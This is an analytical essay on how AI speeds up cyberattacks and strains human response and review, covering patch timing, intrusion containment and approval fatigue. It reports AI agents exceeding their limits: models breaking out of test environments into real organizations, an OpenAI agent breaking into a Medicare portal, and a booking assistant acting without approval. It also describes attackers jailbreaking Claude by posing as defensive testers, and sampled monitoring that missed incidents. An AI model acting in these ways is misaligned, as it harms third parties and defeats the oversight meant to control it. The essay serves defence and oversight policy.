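The researchers then ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts that had no known flaw. This cost $1.22 per contract, or $3,476 in total. GPT-5 found two flaws, worth $3,694 together. The cost per success was $1,738 and the average takings were $1,847. Dividing the first by the second gives a margin of 0.94. By this measure, the price barrier had narrowly failed when the researchers ran the test in October 2025. One fewer success would have turned the small profit into a loss. But the flaws were real, and four days later an attacker independently used one of them to take about $1,000.

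Costs were also falling fast. Xiao and colleagues report that the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70.2% over four generations of Claude models, so the same budget bought about 3.4 times as many exploits as six months earlier. Elsewhere they give the fall as 65.8%, which works out to 2.9 times as many. If these rates held for a full year, the same budget would buy between 8 and 11 times as many exploits, even with no change in the price of a token. If the cost per flaw fell tenfold, to $174, contracts holding a tenth as much money would become worth attacking.

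### A company that takes 14 days

If a company installs every security update 14 days after its release, how well this protects it depends on what has to happen within those 14 days.

| Event | Time after the fix or publication | Margin | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model triggers the flaw, starting from the fix | 35 minutes | 0.002 | Passed by February 2026 |
| Attackers somewhere use the flaw, Google's mean | −7 days | Below 0 | About late 2022 |
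| Attackers somewhere use the flaw, VulnCheck's median | 80 days | 5.7 | About mid-2029 |

The first row shows that the company can no longer assume that attackers lack an exploit. Even the three days in CISA's directive are more than a hundred times as long as the 35 minutes.

The second date comes from interpolating Google's averages between 2022 and 2023. The third assumes that VulnCheck's median keeps falling by a factor of about 1.7 a year, as it did between 2025 and the first half of 2026. That rate comes from only two values, so the date could easily be several years off. The median is also a lenient standard, because attackers exploit half of these flaws sooner.

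VulnCheck's figures also allow a more direct estimate of how often 14 days is fast enough. Attackers began using 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. They attacked 116 of them on or before the day of publication, too early for any update schedule to help, and another 75 within 31 days of publication. According to Gerlach, Google has found that 12% of already-disclosed flaws come under attack within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. If the 75 followed the same pattern, attackers used about 50 of them before day 14, and the company would have installed the updates in time for the remaining two thirds of the 495.

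Installing updates in three days instead would reduce the 50 to about 24, which is worthwhile, but it would not change the 116.

Few of the 495 flaws affect any one company. The US telecom company Verizon studies more than 13,000 organizations each year, and CyberScoop reports that the median one used to have 11 flaws from CISA's catalog to patch. CPO Magazine reports that the number has since risen by about half, to roughly 16. If attacks on a tenth of those begin between publication and day 14, as in VulnCheck's data, the company patches one or two flaws a year after attacks have begun, and the early attackers may well be targeting other companies. The danger is greater for a company whose vulnerable equipment can be reached from the internet, because attackers can scan for such equipment and try to break into all of it.

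Attackers also ignore most flaws. VulnCheck counted one newly exploited flaw for every 70 or so published in the first half of 2026. If attackers use so few because writing exploits takes skilled work, cheap models should let them use many more. At $4.02 per attempt, one attempt on each of Microsoft's 1,400 October fixes would cost about $5,600. The real cost would probably be higher, because Microsoft doesn't publish most of its source code, so an attacker would have to compare compiled programs.

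So far there is little sign of such a surge. About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 came under attack within 31 days, in line with the previous two years. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI's help. VulnCheck concludes that the effect of AI has been "real but modest". The work of finding targets and making money from break-ins may be what limits attackers now.

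That evidence ends in June, though. *authorized speed* relays Joshua Saxe's argument that attackers had been wary of commercial models because the providers keep logs. In June, a capable open-weight model came out that attackers could run privately, which removed the risk of being logged. If Saxe is right, data from before the summer may be of little use for predicting 2027.

### Finding flaws faster than users can install fixes

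Defenders have the same models and often use them first. Silvanovich says Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software that once yielded a few a year. Schneier sees Microsoft's record updates as a case of AI helping defenders more than attackers, because every flaw Microsoft finds and fixes first is one fewer for attackers to discover. Anthropic includes a suggested patch with its reports when it can, and other developers are using models to prove that parts of their software are free of certain flaws.

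Writing fixes can still be a bottleneck. In May, Anthropic announced 23,019 findings from its models, but VulnCheck could trace only 126 of them to published CVE entries. VulnCheck takes this as a sign of hype, but the gap may also exist because people have to confirm and fix each flaw. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed its 90-day deadline without publication and gave their maintainers 30 more days.

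Organizations then have to install the fixes, which is taking them longer. CyberScoop reports that the organizations in Verizon's study took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw, up from 32 a year earlier, and fully patched only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog, down from 38%. The data end in October 2025, before the largest updates. Microsoft found that fewer than half of the company computers it sampled had installed an update two weeks after its release, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026).

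Some users can't install a fix because it hasn't reached them yet. Linux developers first publish a kernel fix in the main version, where attackers can read it. Other developers then adapt it for older versions, and the companies behind Ubuntu, Android and other systems adapt it again. Pu and colleagues cite research showing that this often takes dozens of days and sometimes more than half a year.

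AI could speed up the adapting and some of the testing. It helps less with the need to restart machines or the risk that an update will break something else. A hospital may have to confirm that a patient monitor still works with the new software, and may need the manufacturer's approval before changing it. A chemical plant that runs day and night may be able to update its control computers only when production stops. If it stops twice a year, a fix waits three months on average, so it makes little difference if a model writes the fix in an hour instead of a week. Under its new policy, Anthropic will agree on longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, although attackers may act before those periods end.

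If a fix can't arrive in time, an organization can switch off the vulnerable feature or disconnect the machine from the internet. An exploit that a model wrote in 35 minutes is useless against a machine the attacker can't reach. Disconnecting the machine protects it only until the attacker gets into the same network some other way. After that, its safety depends on how quickly the staff notice the intrusion.

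## Human responders racing an intrusion

An intruder in a company's network often starts on a machine of little value, such as a salesperson's laptop. The intruder looks for passwords on it, uses them to get onto a second machine, and repeats this until they find something worth stealing or holding for ransom. The repair may take an afternoon if the company catches the intruder on the laptop, but it can take weeks once the intruder has spread to fifty machines.

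Catching an intruder usually takes four steps. Monitoring software detects unusual activity and raises an alert. An analyst then triages the alert, quickly checking whether it deserves attention, since most alerts are harmless. If it does, someone investigates what happened. Finally, responders contain the intrusion by cutting the machine off from the network and canceling any stolen passwords. The margin is the time the intruder needs to reach a second machine, divided by the time from first entry to containment.

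### Measuring the intruder

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. For criminals (as opposed to government spies), the average in 2025 was 29 minutes. CrowdStrike calls this a 65% increase in speed from 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds.

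Google's Mandiant publishes two other measures. Some gangs specialize in breaking in and then hand the access to another group, which steals data or installs ransomware. The median time from entry to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The second measure, dwell time, is how long an intruder is inside before anyone notices.

| Measure | Starts at | Ends at | Earlier figure | 2025 |
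|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time, mean | First entry | Second machine | About 48 minutes (2024) | 29 minutes |
| Hand-off time, median | First entry | Another gang takes over | Over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds |
| Dwell time, median | First entry | Detection | 11 days (previous report) | 14 days |

The 22-second hand-off doesn't require AI. Kutscher explains that the gangs who break in increasingly install the second group's preferred malware during the first infection, so the hand-off is quick because the two groups arranged it beforehand. Help Net Security reports that hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022.

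The change still matters for triage, because teams rank alerts by severity and a malicious advertisement that infects one laptop ranks low. When the ransomware group took eight hours to arrive, a team could leave such an alert until later in the shift. Mandiant now warns that "minor" alerts can very quickly become major compromises.

Dwell time rose while the other two fell. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to long-running espionage and to North Korean IT workers who get hired under false identities. Some of these intruders hide in devices at the edge of the network, such as routers, which typically lack the monitoring that would expose them. Answering an alert in five minutes instead of an hour doesn't help a company that notices nothing for 14 days.

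CrowdStrike and Mandiant both sell security services, and their figures come from their own work. The Mandiant data cover more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, but companies mostly call investigators after something has gone wrong. Average breakout time leaves out intruders whom defenders stop on the first machine, because they never break out. If defenders get better at stopping slow intruders, the average falls even though no intruder has sped up, so better defense could explain part of the drop from 48 minutes to 29.

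CrowdStrike also counted 89% more AI-enabled attacks in 2025. AI may have shortened breakout times, but this increase doesn't prove it, because criminals were already automating these steps with ordinary scripts.

Government agencies also describe intrusions as getting faster, but they don't provide an independent measurement of speed. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says that AI tools let intruders work at greater speed and scale, but gives no times. An FBI alert from November, republished in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), says some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The alert cites another source for this figure, which matches one from Microsoft.

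### One intrusion, minute by minute

The times below are assumptions about a fairly good security team. Published averages would be hard to apply, because a bank with analysts on duty all night has little in common with a school that has one technician. The alert comes after one minute, and an analyst picks it up ten minutes later. Triage takes five minutes and investigation takes 20. Getting permission to disconnect the machine and doing so takes another ten.

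The intruder's times come from different intrusions. The four-minute theft is a CrowdStrike case that Salivio (2026) describes in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*.

| Time since entry | Intruder | Security team |
|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | Hands over to another gang (median) | |
| 27 seconds | Reaches a second machine (fastest case) | |
| 1 minute | | Software raises an alert |
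| 4 minutes | Starts copying data (one case) | |
| 11 minutes | | Analyst opens the alert |
| 16 minutes | | Triage ends, investigation begins |
| 29 minutes | Reaches a second machine (average) | |
| 36 minutes | | Investigation ends |
| 46 minutes | | Team disconnects the laptop |

The average intruder spreads after triage, while the team is still investigating. The team could still contain the intruder in time by disconnecting the laptop right after triage and investigating later. It could save more time by deciding in advance which machines an analyst may disconnect without asking. CISA similarly recommends naming the people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions".

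The next table compares four arrangements. The expiry dates assume that breakout times keep falling 1.65-fold a year, counting from mid-2025. That rate comes from only two values, so the later dates are very rough.

| Arrangement | Time to containment | Margin | Expiry date | Intruders who spread first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate, then ask permission | 46 minutes | 0.6 | Summer 2024 | 80% |
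| Ask permission right after triage | 26 minutes | 1.1 | Autumn 2025 | 59% |
| Analyst disconnects after triage, no permission needed | 17 minutes | 1.7 | Summer 2026 | 44% |
| Software disconnects without a person | 2 minutes | 14.5 | Late 2030 | 7% |

The last column matters more than the margin. It assumes that an intruder who hasn't yet spread is equally likely to do so in any given minute, with an average of 29 minutes. The share who spread within T minutes is then

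1 − e^(−T / 29)

A team that takes 26 minutes to respond is faster than the average breakout time, but under the assumed distribution, 59% of intruders still spread before it acts, because a few very slow intruders raise the average. Real breakout times may be distributed differently, but if some are as short as 27 seconds, some intruders will spread before even a very fast team can act.

The ten-minute wait before an analyst opens the alert is also fragile. Suppose that one analyst handles alerts that arrive at random and take five minutes each on average, so the most the analyst can handle is 12 an hour. By a standard formula from queueing theory, the average wait in hours is

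(a / 12) / (12 − a)

where a is the number of alerts per hour. Eight alerts an hour give a wait of ten minutes. Ten give 25 minutes, and 11 give 55. At 12 or more, the queue grows without limit. An attacker doesn't need to be quicker to defeat such a team, because a few more noisy attempts each hour will slow down its response to all of them. In Jones (2026), *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, researchers at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks warn that teams will need structural changes to handle the workload.

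These times also apply only when somebody is at work. A team that works 40 hours a week is absent for 76% of the week. A break-in on Friday evening may take more than 60 hours to contain.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its programming agent, Claude Code, to carry out intrusions. The company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002.

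The group tried to get into about 30 organizations around the world, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some attempts succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* that the attackers got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as defensive tests for a cybersecurity firm. Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently.

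The 10% to 20% of the work that people do limits how much faster such a campaign can get. If that work also takes 10% to 20% of the time an all-human operation would need, even an infinitely fast model could make the operation only five to ten times as fast. But people's share of the time may differ from their share of the work. A person who leaves a plan unread overnight and then approves it in one minute does almost no work but delays the attack by hours.

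Saving labor probably mattered more than speed. If breaking into one organization by hand takes a skilled person 40 hours, breaking into 30 would take 1,200 hours, or about 30 working weeks. If people did only 10% to 20% of that work, they would need 120 to 240 hours, which a team of three could finish in one or two weeks. Each victim's security team would then face an intruder that can keep working while its operators are busy with another target.

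The 80% to 90% figure warrants caution. It is Anthropic's own estimate, and the law firm and the news site both repeat it from the company's report, so they don't confirm it. The share of "work" could refer to commands, steps or hours, which would give different percentages. Anthropic also has mixed incentives, because the misuse was embarrassing for a company that promotes its safeguards, but the report advertised what Claude could do.

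Anthropic ended the campaign by banning the accounts involved, and it added ways to flag similar attacks. A provider that sees the requests can cut off every intrusion in a campaign at once, without waiting for 30 security teams to each open an alert. It can't do this when attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

A year later, attackers no longer had to build such a system themselves. In July 2026, a developer released ARTEX, a free AI tool for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own network and report the weaknesses. Criminals and state-backed groups adopted it within weeks. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), the operator of such a tool sets a goal, and the software splits it into steps, runs hacking programs and uses their results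 to choose the next step, attacking many targets in parallel.

ARTEX's developer removed it from GitHub on October 8 after reports of abuse, but it kept spreading. A search of web-crawl data from June 1 to November 24 found 8,427 publicly visible control panels for the tool, 90% of which first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers or professional testers, so there are fewer attackers than panels.

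The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency blamed freely available attack tools combined with either cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found that the weaknesses these tools exploited were not new, but that the tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and were cheap to run at scale. They are easy to detect for now because they are noisy, but future versions may be designed for stealth.

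The size of the rise is unclear. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), published three weeks earlier, reported that experts had not yet seen an increase in exploitation to match the growing number of known flaws. AI-assisted attacks could still have risen without raising the total if existing attackers were switching to AI tools. The NCSC gave no counts that would settle this.

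American agencies were equally vague. CISA said on December 1 that it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. The FBI warned on December 5 about campaigns that had been running since at least October. It announced no arrests and did not identify the victims or culprits, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

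Two campaigns show what the tools can do. Microsoft found that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX to attack customers of the software company ConnectWise. Its agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 customers. In several attacks, less than three hours after first targeting an organization, the group had obtained privileged access, which lets an intruder change settings and read other people's data. In another campaign, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

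CrowdStrike studied a third campaign, by a group it calls Vapor Panda. The group targeted more than 200 organizations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine of them. A low success rate matters less to attackers when software makes the attempts. It also suggests that ordinary defenses stopped most of the attacks, which fits the NCSC's view that good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

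In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks, so the three hours may include some time spent waiting for an operator. If the tools come to need less supervision, that time could shrink even if the models generate output no faster.

### Containment without waiting for a person

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) advises organizations to automate basic containment. Software would revoke compromised credentials and isolate affected machines, and staff would review its actions afterwards. In the timeline above, this would cut the time to containment from 46 minutes to two.

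Disconnecting a machine is easy to automate, but the software will sometimes disconnect the wrong one. Suppose that an alert has probability p of being real, that a false alarm costs D in lost work, and that a real intruder would do extra damage L while a person decided what to do. Automatic containment is worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × D

which rearranges to

p > D / (L + D)

If isolating a laptop costs $100 of someone's time and waiting for a person would allow $50,000 of damage on average, the software should act even when only one alert in 500 is real. For a server that processes customers' orders, where an outage costs $100,000 and waiting would allow $1 million of damage, the software should act only if at least one alert in 11 is real.

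Companies can therefore start by automating the response on laptops and individual accounts, and keep a person in charge of the systems whose loss would stop the business. In a hospital, a false alarm that disconnects a patient monitor may be worse than most intrusions. The threshold also falls as attackers speed up, because an intruder can do more harm while a person is deciding, which raises L. If L for the order server rose to $5 million, automatic disconnection would be worthwhile if at least one alert in 51 were real.

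The FBI's data can cause false alarms. Its warning lists network addresses that attackers had used, 102 of them according to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. Cloud companies reassign addresses, so one that belonged to an attacker in October might belong to a supplier in December. The FBI tells organizations to check each address before blocking it, which again takes somebody's time unless software can do it.

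Attackers can also imitate an attack on purpose to make an automatic system shut out honest users, much as someone can lock another person's account by repeatedly entering wrong passwords. A sensible precaution is to cap how many machines the software may isolate in an hour without approval, and to make every action quick to undo. The cap would let a very fast intruder reach more machines, so a company has to weigh that risk against the disruption from false alarms.

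Isolating machines doesn't help when no alert appears. The FBI notes that attackers increasingly take over service accounts (accounts that programs use to talk to one another) and access tokens, whose activity is hard to tell from normal business. A two-minute response also would not have stopped the 27-second breakout. Other measures work without anybody reacting. CISA recommends dividing networks into separate segments and giving each account only the permissions it needs, so that a stolen password gives access to little. The FBI suggests replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived tokens that have narrow permissions. Against a fast intruder, the narrow permissions probably help more than the short lifetime, because an agent can use a 15-minute token hundreds of times before it expires.

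The NCSC is more doubtful about letting AI agents run a company's defense. David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, has said that such systems are not yet mature enough to rely on and that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), he cites the researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. For example, a defender's agent may need the sales department's consent to take the order system offline.

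This doesn't conflict with the FBI's advice. A fixed rule that isolates a laptop when certain malware runs on it needs no AI, and people can test it in advance. An agent that decides what to shut down is harder to test. Futurescot describes the NCSC's longer-term plan, in which "red" agents look for weaknesses in a system and "blue" agents detect and contain breaches at machine speed.

### Deadlines for reporting a breach

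Laws on reporting breaches also date from a time of slower attacks. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, requires organizations to report a breach of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours. The NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, requires organizations in sectors such as energy and health to give an early warning of serious incidents within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours.

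Both periods begin when the organization becomes aware of the incident. With Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days, a report at the 72-hour limit would reach the regulator 17 days after the break-in. At CrowdStrike's average, an intruder could move between machines about 149 times in those 72 hours.

Reporting, however, is meant to let regulators check that the organization is dealing with the problem and to let customers change their passwords. It was never meant to stop an intrusion at the organization that reports it, so its usefulness doesn't depend much on how fast the intruder was. Even if a theft took four minutes, people whose addresses and dates of birth were stolen benefit from learning about it on the third day.

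When a report is meant to protect other organizations, the usefulness of its deadline depends on how fast the attackers move. In the ConnectWise case, the attackers needed less than three hours to gain privileged access to some customers and could work on many at once. If they had started on all of these customers together, a warning after 24 hours would have come more than 21 hours too late. It would still have helped organizations that the group attacked the following week.

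Cutting the legal time limit for reporting an incident to a few hours might achieve less than it seems. It would take responders away from containment to fill in forms, and their first account is often wrong. Official warnings can also take far longer to appear than the reports they are based on. The FBI traced malicious use of ARTEX back to at least August, but it issued its first alert about the tool on November 13, at least ten weeks later. Part of that delay may have been the time it took to recognize that separate incidents involved the same tool.

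For fast attacks, it would be better to separate the technical warning from the legal report. Software could share the attacker's file names and the names of stolen accounts within minutes, and a person could describe the incident to the regulator within days. When attackers misuse a supplier's own credentials, as they did at ConnectWise, the supplier may be able to cancel those credentials for every customer at once, including customers who haven't read the warning.

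## Human approval and review of what AI agents do

Organizations also have to supervise the AI agents they run. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an intelligence agency that also handles cybersecurity, passed on a news report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list without its user's approval, and couldn't undo it.

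Approving agents' actions beforehand works only if people can judge the actions as fast as agents propose them. People can also review actions afterwards, but they have to do it soon enough to limit the damage.

### How many actions people can judge

Suppose that agents propose A actions an hour, that N people review them, and that each person can properly judge r actions an hour. Then

share properly reviewed ≤ N × r / A

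The fraction on the right is the margin of human review. When it is below 1, either some actions go ahead without proper review or the agents have to wait.

If five programmers each run four coding agents, and each agent proposes 60 actions an hour that need approval, such as running a command or deleting a file, the team has 1,200 actions to review every hour. If a careful review takes 30 seconds, a programmer who did nothing else could review 120 actions an hour, and the whole team could review 600, or half. If each programmer can spare only ten minutes an hour, the team can review 100 actions, or about 8%.

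| Agents per programmer | Actions per agent per hour | Total per hour | Margin, reviewing full time | Margin, ten minutes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 60 | 1,200 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 144 | 2,880 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

The last row assumes that the agents work 2.4 times as fast, the same speedup that the form-filling agent in the earlier example got from a faster model. Cheaper inference lowers the margin too, because the team can afford more agents. If the number of actions triples every year, a margin of 10 lasts about two years.

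If an agent has to wait for permission, reviewers can check every action before it happens. But the agents in the middle row would then run at 8% of their possible speed, and a programmer can restore full speed by clicking "approve" without reading.

### One target every 86 seconds

Military targeting has the same problem with far more at stake. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Maven is Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps the military choose and manage targets.

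That is one target every 86 seconds, or about 42 an hour. Reviewers may have had longer than 86 seconds to judge each target, because many people can work in parallel and planners may have checked some targets before the war. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, 14 reviewers working at the same time could keep up. If it takes two hours, because somebody has to find recent pictures and find out who uses the building, the military would need about 83 reviewers at a time, or 250 over three shifts.

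The pace alone therefore can't show whether people reviewed the targets properly. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence and that this would lead to mistakes.

One strike that day hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) puts the number of children killed at 123. A UN mission counted 157 dead and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

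AI's role is disputed. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Press reports citing US officials say that US forces were involved and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, while David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believes a human made the final decision.

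The last two accounts can both be true, because a person can approve a target that software recommended based on old information. If that happened in Minab, the approval couldn't have helped unless the approver had time to look for newer information, so a realistic value of r has to include that time.

People also make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks AI that merely copies current military tasks can speed up this kind of error, and that the biggest risk is failing to check the results afterwards.

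### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are approving commands without review, because most commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Some may want a different design, so the two rates measure different things. Still, users who reject plans this often must be reading them, and an agent presents far fewer plans than commands.

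To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. A classifier (here, an AI model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) stopped 89% of the same commands.

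| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed the commands the classifier let through, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%, barely better than the classifier alone. The testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too.

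Testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 240 prompts an hour, each programmer in the team of five above would reach the fiftieth prompt in under 13 minutes.

The study probably understates how careful people can be, because the paid testers were working in someone else's practice environment and had nothing to lose. Anthropic was also testing its own product. But real users look for ways to avoid the prompts too. By June 2026, 62% of them had either used a mode that skips all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text commands that can do almost anything on a computer.

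People behaved similarly in older experiments that didn't flood them with prompts. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's advice instead of checking for oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of important events, while those whose aid failed to point out these events responded correctly to 59%, even though the instruments showed them.

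Experts are less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but it still happens. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from AI (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

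### Finding an incident months later

Reviewing an agent's records afterwards interrupts nobody, and the reviewer can choose when to do it. But it can take a long time, as Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows. In four incidents, its models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been instructed to attack fictional targets and told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

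Anthropic started looking for incidents in its test runs only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that OpenAI models had escaped from a test and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 runs on July 23 and found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

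The search had missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and disclosed it in September. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

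People could not have read all 481 million transcripts. At one minute each, that would take about 4,000 people working for a year, and the flagged transcripts alone would take 77 people. One minute is also far too low an estimate. The 1,022 pages of reasoning from the run in which Mythos 5 struggled with a CAPTCHA would take 34 hours to read at two minutes a page.

Yet these agents were slow enough for a person to intervene. Even the shortest run took about ten hours, so someone who checked every two hours would have had several chances to stop it, but nobody was watching. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they happened but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

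A sample is a poor way to find rare events. The three incidents found in July involved six runs. If a company reviews a random share s of its runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the six is

1 − (1 − s)^6

which is about 6% for a 1% sample. For a 95% chance, the company would have to review 39% of all runs, and the reviewer would still have to recognize the problem.

Checking every two hours would not have prevented all the harm. All 15 installations of Mythos 5's malicious package happened within about an hour, before PyPI's security systems removed it.

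Even with the transcripts, it was hard to tell what had gone wrong. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later reran the models from various points with altered evidence and concluded that they had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. A reviewer who only reads what an agent wrote about its actions can make the same mistake.

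### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took longer to report one of its incidents, which *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs from documents released in parliament. On June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get private data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

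| Stage | Dates | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record | June 19 to August 12 | Up to 54 days |
| Internal record to email to the Australian agency | August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days |
| Email to first reading | September 10 to 11 | 1.5 days |
| First reading to confirmation of the flaw | September 11 to 15 | 4 days |
| Confirmation to the prime minister's office | September 15 to 19 | 4 days |

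OpenAI found the break-in by searching billions of past runs. Live monitoring could have removed most of the first delay. The later delays came after someone at OpenAI knew about the break-in, so better monitoring would not have shortened them. OpenAI took four weeks to send an email, which went to a public inbox that the agency's security team checked once a day.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI apologized on September 28. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company acknowledges that its models accessed government websites without authorization and that it should have responded better.

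### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They also have to stay aware of automation bias. The act set August 2026 as the requirement's start date for most of these systems, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it by up to 16 months.

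The article sets no minimum time per decision and no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. An employer could ask one reviewer to confirm 1,000 automated rejections in an eight-hour day, which leaves 29 seconds for each. A regulator or court would have to decide whether that is effective oversight.

The act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This halves the number of matches a team can review. The second check also adds less protection if both people start from the same suggested match, because automation bias could lead them to the same mistake.

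Article 14 wouldn't normally apply to either example above, because the act excludes systems used only for military purposes and most coding agents don't count as high-risk.

Governments have said even less about how human control should work in war. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. China said in its account of the talks that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

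A promise that humans will be "involved" is easy to keep no matter how fast decisions are made. If Petraeus is right, the Minab strike met that standard. To limit the pace, a commitment would have to specify how much time or fresh evidence each decision needs.

### Automatic blocking under human rules

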